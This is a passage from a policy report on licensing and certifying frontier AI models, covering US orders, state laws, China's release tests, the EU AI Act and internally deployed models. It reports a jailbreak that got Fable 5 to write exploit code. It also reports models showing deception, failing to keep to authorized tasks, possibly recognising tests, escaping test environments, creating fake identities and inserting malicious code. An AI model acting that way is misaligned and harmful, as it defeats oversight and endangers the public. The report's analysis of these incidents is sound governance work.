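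Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce has 180 days to write the rules for licensing IVOs. The largest existing developers must then have an IVO within a year of the first license issued to one with room for a client. If the law took effect on January 1, 2027, they might not need an IVO until mid-2028, even if Commerce issued the first license as soon as its rules were ready. If Commerce never licensed one, the duty would never begin. A single IVO with room for one client would start the one-year period for every developer, including those it couldn't serve.

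ARI's plan avoids this dependence by starting with government examiners, but it would need many of them. The plan covers five kinds of risk, so examining six developers twice for each risk would take 60 examinations per cycle. ARI expects that the government could maintain the necessary expertise but probably couldn't handle that volume as the industry grows.

OpenAI suggests faster hiring at competitive pay, temporary government posts for AI researchers, access to classified computers and grants for new evaluation organizations. Anthropic would add pooled industry funding. Money can help quickly with routine testing. Training people who can judge a safety case or find a new attack takes longer, and the developers are trying to hire the same people.

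### Constitutional questions

A rule requiring approval before release could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which makes it very hard for the US government to require permission before someone speaks or publishes. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. It's less clear that the amendment protects model weights, which are billions of numbers that no person can read. Publishing an open-weight model looks more like speech than selling access to a service does, so the rule might be lawful for paid services but not for open-weight models.

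The reason for blocking a model also matters. A rule against systems that carry out cyberattacks concerns what the systems do. Blocking a model for being too persuasive would be much harder to defend, which could be a problem for the harmful manipulation category in ARI's plan.

If courts treated a release as speech, they might apply *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and prove that the law didn't protect it. ARI's plan fits this fairly well, because an emergency order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. Anthropic's October bill fits too. The FRONTIER Act is more vulnerable to a challenge on these grounds, because a developer can't bring an ordinary legal challenge until there is a final order, which could take 45 days, though companies can argue at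 any time that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional.

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process generally requires notice and a hearing before the government takes away something valuable. Courts allow officials to act first in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows. The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern. It also has the Attorney General sue for fines in court, which should help the fines withstand a challenge based on *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that a securities regulator couldn't impose fines for fraud without offering a jury trial.

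The Constitution also limits how much government power Congress can give to private bodies. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the government had a chance to review the decision. Hassabis's proposed body would risk the same objection if its test result alone could keep a model out of the United States. Having an official make the final decision would reduce the risk, and both ARI and the FRONTIER Act do this.

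Finally, an agency needs a law authorizing it to approve releases. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims a new power of great economic and political importance. A general approval system built on export controls might fail that test, although courts often defer more to the government on national security. Until Congress passes one of these bills, officials who want to stop a release must rely on laws written for other purposes.

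## What national requirements have done so far

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to take two AI models off the market. China has tested hundreds of AI services before release, three American states have passed laws requiring developers to publish their safety plans, and the EU has gained the power to withdraw a model. None of these governments used chip locks or attestation, so their experience is mostly evidence about what ordinary law and testing can do.

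### The June order

The White House order of June 2, 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The access lasts up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The stated aim is to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

Some press reports described this as a 30-day review before public release, but Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't mention the public at that stage. The order also doesn't limit how long a model can stay with the trusted partners. A developer could therefore give the government its 30 days, share the model with selected companies, and still not know when it could sell the model to everyone else.

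The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. According to Just Security, it couldn't lawfully have created one, because it invokes no statute that would authorize it. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order builds the government benchmark a mandatory scheme would need to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

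The order is a partial step toward technical certification. Its benchmark determines which models are covered, but the order doesn't specify what a covered model must do to pass.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of organizations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

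Amazon researchers then found a narrower trick that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone.

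The letter gave no details of the security concern, but officials gave their reasons anonymously. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report in which one official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. According to the Atlantic Council, a senior White House official told Politico that the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and turned to export controls only as a last resort. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration also feared military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse such models.

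Anthropic replied that the trick exposed no unusual capability. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. If they are right, the shutdown kept very little from an attacker who knew the Amazon trick.

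The best argument for the order seems to be that the government needed time to repair its systems before somebody found a better way around Fable's safeguards. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so only those safeguards kept the public from using the strongest hacking abilities then available. An official could accept that the first bypass was minor and still want that time. But that argument applies to any model with those abilities, and the government had already helped test this one before its release. The government published no evidence of its own, so outsiders have to rely mostly on Anthropic's account.

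The order did change the model's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. If it blocked exactly 99% and each attempt were independent, a user would have about a 50% chance of getting through at least once in 69 attempts. Anthropic says the few responses that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

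CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation center, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both sets extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's technical experts thought well of safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate.

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed the conditions in a letter, which Sobhan summarizes. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Mythos stayed limited to approved American organizations. Lutnick wrote in a public post that the government had worked with Anthropic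 to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. The word "approve" is odd because the United States has no approval requirement.

Customers were harmed most. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and businesses that had built products on it lost access without warning. Other developers learned that the same thing could happen to them, but not how to avoid it. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* says the letter required export licenses and reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on rules about foreign military intelligence. Commerce published nothing about it in the Federal Register, where agencies normally announce their rules.

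As a test of enforcement, the episode has a clear result. One country could stop a hosted model within hours, using existing law and no special chips, because the developer was within its reach and controlled the servers. But it was a demonstration of legal power. Nobody used a technical method to establish that Fable failed a standard in June or met one in July, since there was no published standard. Better technology would have made the order less disruptive, because a company that could verify its users' nationality wouldn't have had to cut off Americans as well. (Transformer suspects that cutting off everyone was the aim all along.)

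### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The government handled OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, differently. Before its launch, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit it to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source said officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

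OpenAI complied, launching a limited preview on June 26 instead of the open launch it had planned. The administration cleared a broad release on July 8, so the direct delay was about twelve days. OpenAI objected to making such a process the default, saying it would keep the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The company described its cooperation as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

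This procedure was closer to a release approval than the Fable order was, because officials saw the model before the public did and most users didn't lose a service they already relied on. But neither the government nor OpenAI has published a test that GPT-5.6 had to pass, so it's impossible to tell whether the twelve days reduced any risk. OpenAI's agreement is also hard to treat as entirely voluntary, because the government had just shut down a competitor's model.

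The repeatable process was supposed to come from the framework required by the June order. Officials met the August 1 deadline, but the White House wouldn't disclose what was in the framework or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In early November the government declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

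There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they don't justify hiding the deadlines or the appeals process. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, cites the encryption export rules, under which the government published the key length that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods classified.

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, suggests judging the framework by whether a developer can find out which models it covers, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how to challenge a decision, and what the public will learn. The order partly settles the first two by using a classified hacking benchmark to decide which models are covered and limiting reviews to 30 days. But the GPT-5.6 case showed that nobody outside government knows when the 30 days start or what happens when they run out. About 100 organizations were on the approved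 list in early August, and the government hadn't published how it chose them.

Critics call this licensing without rules. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together let the president decide what standards models must meet and when companies may release them, though no single step amounts to licensing. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He worries that a president could use the same secret process to reward friends or demand changes in what models say. In *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal site Lawfare in October 2026, he was still asking which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

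The complaint also comes from outside the president's political opposition. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favors fast technological progress, described the system as involuntary licensing. It added that nobody knew the requirements, apparently not even the administration.

"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of what happened in June, when two leading developers could not offer their new models freely until the government agreed. It's harder to say whether the description still fits, because little is public about how officials have used the framework since August.

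The White House has also tried a lighter approach. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page accord, summarized in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, have internal teams check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the results. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* reports that in early December the companies promised to create the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and that they want the oversight committee to meet by January 31, 2027. These dates will at least make it possible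 to check whether the companies did what they promised.

The government has little capacity to check AI systems itself. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story in Spanish, reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has had no permanent director since its last one resigned after a few months, and it has stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems operate. (The government recently added the word "superintelligence" to the agency's name, so its initials are now CAISSI.) Such an agency could probably help test a few models a year, but it would struggle to run a certification scheme that companies could rely on for timely decisions.

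### State laws

Three states have gone further than Congress in putting duties on developers of the most powerful models. The duties are mostly about disclosure.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties on large developers | Approval needed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | No |
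| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and imposes its strictest requirements on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must describe how they test for and address catastrophic risks, and must then do what they described. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

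California's SB 53 makes a developer's safety promises enforceable but sets no minimum for what the developer must promise. Suppose a developer's framework promises not to release a model that could help make a biological weapon until its safeguards have withstood a month of expert attacks. If the developer releases the model after a week, the state can go to court. But if the framework had promised only "appropriate testing", a week might have been enough. The law is therefore a weak safety standard but a fairly good transparency rule. It also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the state a way to punish a developer that hides a bad test result.

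New York came closer to a release rule with a bill its legislature passed in 2025, which would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Similarly, California passed SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The leading developers opposed or criticized the stricter rules in both states, and legislators accepted weaker ones that could become law.

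Even the stricter bills left the developer to judge its own model first. Certification would have required either an office with the staff and computers to test leading models or licensed evaluators, and no state had either. New York's law sets up an office within its financial regulator that could eventually build some of that expertise.

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can expose a company that ignores its own framework, but it isn't tied to a particular model, so a developer could release several models between audits.

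None of the three laws tests technical enforcement. They may still make it easier to introduce later, because they require developers to write down the plans that an inspector would check their tests against.

### China's tests before release

China has the longest-running national system in which AI services are tested before the public can use them. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, the rules cover most general-purpose chatbots.

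Filing in China involves officials from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, putting questions to companies' models, the Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024). An employee of one company said officials came to its office to do this. The company failed the first time without a clear explanation and passed on the second attempt, after a process that lasted months, the employee said.

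The technical document TC260-003, which a national standards committee published in 2024, turned the assessment into numbers. These are its main ones:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
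| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced this document in November 2025 and kept the main pass marks for answers. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but a company that wants to complete its filing has a strong reason to follow it.

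The requirement in the last row of the table is a good one that other countries could copy. A chatbot can easily pass a refusal test by refusing everything remotely sensitive. The standard prevents this by also testing questions the chatbot should answer, including some about China's political system. Anthropic ran into a similar problem in June, when the classifier that satisfied the US government also blocked harmless work more often.

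The general test questions cover 31 risks in five groups. The first group, which gets the most questions per risk, concerns content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government, along with terrorism, violence and pornography. The other four groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate answers in services where accuracy is especially important, such as medicine. TC260-003 mentioned longer-term dangers, including AI that copies itself or helps to make biological weapons, but set no numeric test for them.

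These pass marks would be much too low for catastrophic risks. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and pass. The pass mark also applies to all the questions together. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in the bank concern one kind of risk, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them, and the service could get all 25 wrong and still pass. That may be tolerable in a test of whether a chatbot insults people, but not in a test of whether it explains how to make nerve gas.

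A service can also pass by chance. One that gives unacceptable answers 11% of the time, slightly more than the standard allows, would pass a test of 1,000 questions about one time in six. The company also builds the question bank, so it can train the model on the questions. The officials' own questions offer some protection against this.

China's system nevertheless shows that a single country can require numeric tests before release and apply them to hundreds of services without new chips or an international agreement. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, and by November 2025 the number was above 600. The regulator publishes lists of the services that completed the process but not of those that failed or gave up, so the number of releases it has prevented is unknown. The burden it imposes is also hard to measure, beyond individual accounts of delay like the one in the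 Financial Times.

The standard tests the first half of technical enforcement, in which a measured result determines whether a service can launch, but it lacks the second half. A company has to assess the service again after an important update, but the standard doesn't use hashes or attestation to show that the service people are using is the one that passed. If a company launches without filing, officials order it to stop. Enforcement depends on the government's power over the company, as it did for Anthropic in June.

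### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems used for sensitive purposes, such as choosing between job applicants. The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most here, began to apply in August 2025. Every provider of these models must prepare technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. A provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must normally also test the model (including by attacking it), reduce any risks large enough to affect the whole EU market, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

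A provider doesn't need a certificate to put such a model on the market. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model meets or will meet the threshold. Companies that sign the code of practice also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks, normally by the time of release, but they don't have to wait for an answer before releasing the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act binds all five companies, whether or not they signed.

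For the first year, the Commission couldn't enforce these duties with fines. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, 150 times the largest fine in the FRONTIER Act now before Congress.

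The power to evaluate models is the most interesting part for certification. The Commission can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It could use that access to repeat a developer's safety tests, or to check whether the model in use is the one the developer reported on. So the Act gives Europe the legal basis for much of the checking that earlier sections described. Four months is too short to judge whether the AI Office has the people and tools to do it. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

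The EU has delayed the part of the Act that most resembles certification. It requires providers of high-risk systems to show that a system meets the requirements before they sell it. Many can assess their own systems, but some need approval from an independent body, as makers of medical devices often do. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but are now due in December 2027 for most sensitive uses and in August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

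A major reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. The Act sets broad requirements, such as that a high-risk system must be accurate and robust, but engineers need a standard that specifies how to measure this and how much is enough. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered how a company manages quality, which is easier to standardize than the safety of a model.

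The EU had a law, a large market and several years to prepare, but it still couldn't start certification on time because experts hadn't agreed on the tests. The delay affected systems for hiring or credit scoring, where the harms are fairly familiar. Agreeing on a standard for loss of control over an advanced model will probably take longer. For general-purpose models, the EU has avoided the problem for now with a code of practice that lets each developer propose and explain its own risk limits.

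### OpenAI shelves a model

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

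No law required OpenAI to do this, but it is still some of the best evidence that a pass condition can work, because a company under heavy commercial pressure tested a nearly finished product and accepted a bad result. That result also concerned alignment, which is harder to test than hacking ability and which the June order doesn't cover. The direct effect seems to have been a delay of about a month, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company has said its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

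The decision is much weaker evidence for certification by an outside party. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and could have made an exception. A developer that cared less about the result could have kept it quiet and, under most of the laws above, might have legally released the model unless it had promised not to.

It's also unclear how much the successor's release proves. GPT-6.2 may have done better because OpenAI fixed the cause, or partly because it was better at recognizing tests. To have a chance of telling which, an outside certifier would need both models' results and a record of what OpenAI changed in training between them.

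## Foreign developers, open weights and internal use

The letter that shut down Fable 5 would have had little effect on a laboratory in Beijing with no American customers, and none on copies of a model that people had already downloaded. The effectiveness of one country's certificate therefore depends on which developers and copies its law can reach.

### What one country can reach

A government has the most power over developers based in its own territory. It can enter their buildings, question their staff and prosecute their managers, and most checks on training need that kind of access. It can't inspect foreign developers this way, but it can bar uncertified models from its market, regulate data centers in its territory, choose what its own agencies buy, and restrict exports of chips or models.

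| | United States | European Union | A small country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers based there | Most of the leading ones | Few, such as Mistral | Usually none |
| Companies selling there | Leaving would cost them a lot | Leaving would cost them a lot | Leaving would cost them little |
| Data centers located there | More than in any other country | Some large ones | Usually few, though Malaysia and Singapore have many |
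| Government purchasing | One very large buyer | Many separate buyers in 27 countries | One small buyer |
| Exports | The most advanced AI chips | Machines for making chips | Usually nothing that developers need |

The United States can use all of these, and its control over chips extends well beyond its borders. The November rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies gives foreign data centers that already serve such customers 90 days to get a license or risk restrictions on future exports to them, according to The Vanguard USA. The current rule has no safety condition, but Congress could attach one to the same chips, so that a data center in Brazil would need an authorization to train a covered model on them.

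The EU influences foreign developers mainly through access to its market. The AI Act covers any company, wherever it is based, that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and foreign providers generally have to appoint a representative there. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, cite the EU's privacy law as a clear example of a local rule with worldwide effects, because companies such as Apple and Google adopted its policies to keep their European customers. The effects of safety certification might not spread as easily. A company that has tested its model for Europe can show everyone the results, but it could still switch off the European safeguards for customers elsewhere. It can also stay out of the EU market, as Meta partly did when the licenses for some of its Llama models excluded people and companies based in the EU.

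A small country has much less leverage, unless it hosts many chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which could help officials notice a large training run. South Africa is in a more typical position. TechCentral points out that under Hassabis's plan, a body in Washington would decide which models reached African markets, and no African government would have a say. A small country's cheapest option is probably to accept certificates from a larger one and add a few tests of its own, for example in local languages. It would still depend on foreign officials to notice if a certified model changed.

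### Developers that stay away

The mandatory tests in Hassabis's plan would apply to every frontier model, American or foreign, with open or closed weights. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. The plan doesn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu to submit their models. Hassabis told Axios that the prestige of being classed as a frontier developer would attract companies. That might work for a company that wants to sell to American banks, but Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access to AI and has released the company's latest model openly.

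A threat to close the American market works only on a developer that earns money there. Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese models, and both told congressional investigators that they had paid the developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Alibaba therefore has no fees from Airbnb to lose. This could change, since some newer Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. A laboratory that came to rely on payments from such agreements would have a reason to submit its models to American testing.

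In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT there, made several changes and restored it about four weeks later. In January 2025 the same authority questioned DeepSeek, which replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered the service blocked, but anyone in Italy could still download the model weights.

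A developer's refusal to cooperate matters less for an open-weight model, because an evaluator can download the file, run any test and look inside the model without asking. The US government has already done some of this, and it found that a recent Zhipu model was better at hacking than any other open-weight model released so far. The evaluator still can't get the training record or interview the staff. A closed foreign service is harder to test, because the evaluator sees only the answers the company chooses to send. But if the company refuses to cooperate, a government can block the service and punish local companies that resell it.

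### Models that anyone can download

American companies already rely heavily on Chinese open-weight models. In a joint November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China described how three of them use these models. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

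Nobody has a reliable figure for the whole economy. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. In August, 60% of the tokens its American users requested came from open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This leaves out companies that run the models themselves, as Airbnb does, and the many companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. People who use a service for switching between models are also probably more likely than most to pick a cheap one. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, though the committees didn't compare the cost of running a model on one's own machines.

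Uren finds the committees vague about what could go wrong for these companies. That seems fair for the claim that Chinese models may have flaws that ordinary tests miss, as any model may. The evidence on misuse is more specific. The committees report that an American developer found Zhipu's newest model about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, which five months earlier had been considered too dangerous for general release. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the government's own finding supports this result. Removing the model's safeguards takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committees also cite public reports that someone who broke into several large South Korean banks in September and October used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

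Rules on hosting and purchasing could change what law-abiding companies use. The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They would also bar companies from spending federal cybersecurity grants on these models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The government has already banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems. Such rules can influence companies before they become law. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, so a purchasing rule would need a transition period of perhaps a year.

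To enforce a purchasing rule, an agency has to know which models are inside the products it buys. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees recommend an AI bill of materials, which would list each model in a product and ideally the model it was built from. DoorDash already checks the hashes of the model files it downloads, so it could easily fill in much of the list. But if a supplier fine-tunes a Chinese model and renames it, the new file has a different hash, and an inspector may have no simple way to prove its origin. The rule would depend on the supplier's declaration and the penalty for lying, which is usually enough for a company that wants more government contracts.

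A ban based on nationality is also a poor substitute for a safety standard. It would exclude a harmless Chinese translation model but allow a dangerous, untested American one. OpenAI's June blueprint comes closer to a safety standard because its ban on unevaluated frontier models in government applies regardless of where the models were developed. The ban also covers products that rely on such models in sensitive settings.

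Hosting and purchasing rules can protect users from an unsafe model, but they do little to stop criminals from using a model to harm the public. A model with a trillion weights stored in 4 bits each takes up 500 gigabytes, so it fits on a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. A regulator that watches for customers with hundreds of chips won't notice one server, and criminals can also rent the server abroad. Purchasing rules don't affect them because they don't need federal contracts.

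Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls have to act at the right chokepoints. For a future Chinese model, the obvious chokepoint is the computing power needed to train it. Restricting access to that power may delay a dangerous model, but it doesn't make the model safer.

A government can also offer companies a better alternative to foreign open models. The committees propose a national program for American open-weight models, with public computing power and shared testing facilities. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. These measures could move many ordinary users to models tested before release. The American models would have to lack dangerous abilities altogether,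 since users can strip the safeguards from any open model. Removing the ability to write cyberattacks wouldn't hurt Airbnb's customer support assistant, but it might make a model less useful to Cursor, because much of what makes a model good at finding and fixing bugs also makes it good at exploiting them.

### Models that stay inside the company

A release approval comes too late to cover a developer's own use of a model. Suppose a developer finishes training in March, has its staff use the model for coding and experiments until September, and then applies for approval. By the time an evaluator sees the model, it has been running on the company's network for six months. If the developer never applies, no evaluator has to see it.

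According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff were already making heavy use of a model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. People inside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

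Mills relied on more than two dozen sources, whom Axios didn't name, so outsiders can't check the details. The main claims fit what the companies have said publicly. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Unreleased models have also caused harm outside the companies that made them, as in the breach at Hugging Face. A release rule would not have prevented that breach or the incidents described in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The article reports that Anthropic and Meta separately described models getting out of their test environments, and that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake identities online and to insert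 malicious code into an open-source project.

A strict release rule could make the problem worse. If releasing a model requires months of tests and using it internally requires none, a developer has a reason to keep its best model inside the company and use it to help build the next one. The developer could still make money from that model. Mills describes a suggestion that the most capable models stay within the companies while outsiders get access through products for science, mathematics and other fields. If a company sells only a model's output, such as a drug design or a finished program, it's unclear whether that counts as releasing the model. A law would have to settle this, perhaps by counting a model as deployed once the company uses it to do work for customers.

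A training authorization would fill part of the gap, because the developer would have to secure its systems before the weights existed. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the company had delayed the main training run of a recent model to allow for more security, which suggests the demand is feasible. An internal-use rule would add a check after training. For example, before a covered model could run unattended on the company's network, the developer might have to show that a monitor catches most attempts at sabotage and that the model can't reach its own weights. The rule shouldn't apply to every experiment, because developers need to run a model to test it. It could let staff test the model in an isolated environment and require permission before they connect it to anything important.

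Current proposals only partly address internal use. The FRONTIER Act's verifier reports and emergency orders would cover internal models, but six months between reports is a long time for a model that improves the company's research every week. After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). OpenAI's blueprint proposes periodic outside assessments of highly capable internal deployments, but these would inform policymakers without stopping any deployment. The blueprint's duty to report serious incidents covers "deployed models", which might leave out a breach by a model still in testing.

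The EU has less power over internal use than over releases. According to the preamble to the AI Act, a model used only for a company's internal processes generally doesn't count as being on the market, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. Even without that exception, European inspectors would struggle to examine a model that never left California. Internal use is therefore mainly a matter for the developer's home country. The United States has the most to gain from a rule on internal use because it can inspect the companies most likely to have these models, but it can't inspect an internal model in Beijing.

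### Whether developers would move

Companies sometimes respond to a strict law by threatening to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and it still sells there. No leading developer appears to have moved its headquarters to escape a safety rule. This is fairly weak evidence that developers would stay under stricter rules, because the rules so far have mostly required them to publish documents. A ban on large training runs would give them a much stronger reason to leave.

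Developers can move their computing abroad more easily than their laboratories. The National Law Review describes data centers in Southeast Asia whose chips Chinese developers use remotely while they and their staff stay in China. Small companies can move too. Manus, a Chinese start-up that built an AI agent on other companies' models and had no giant data center to leave behind, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025.

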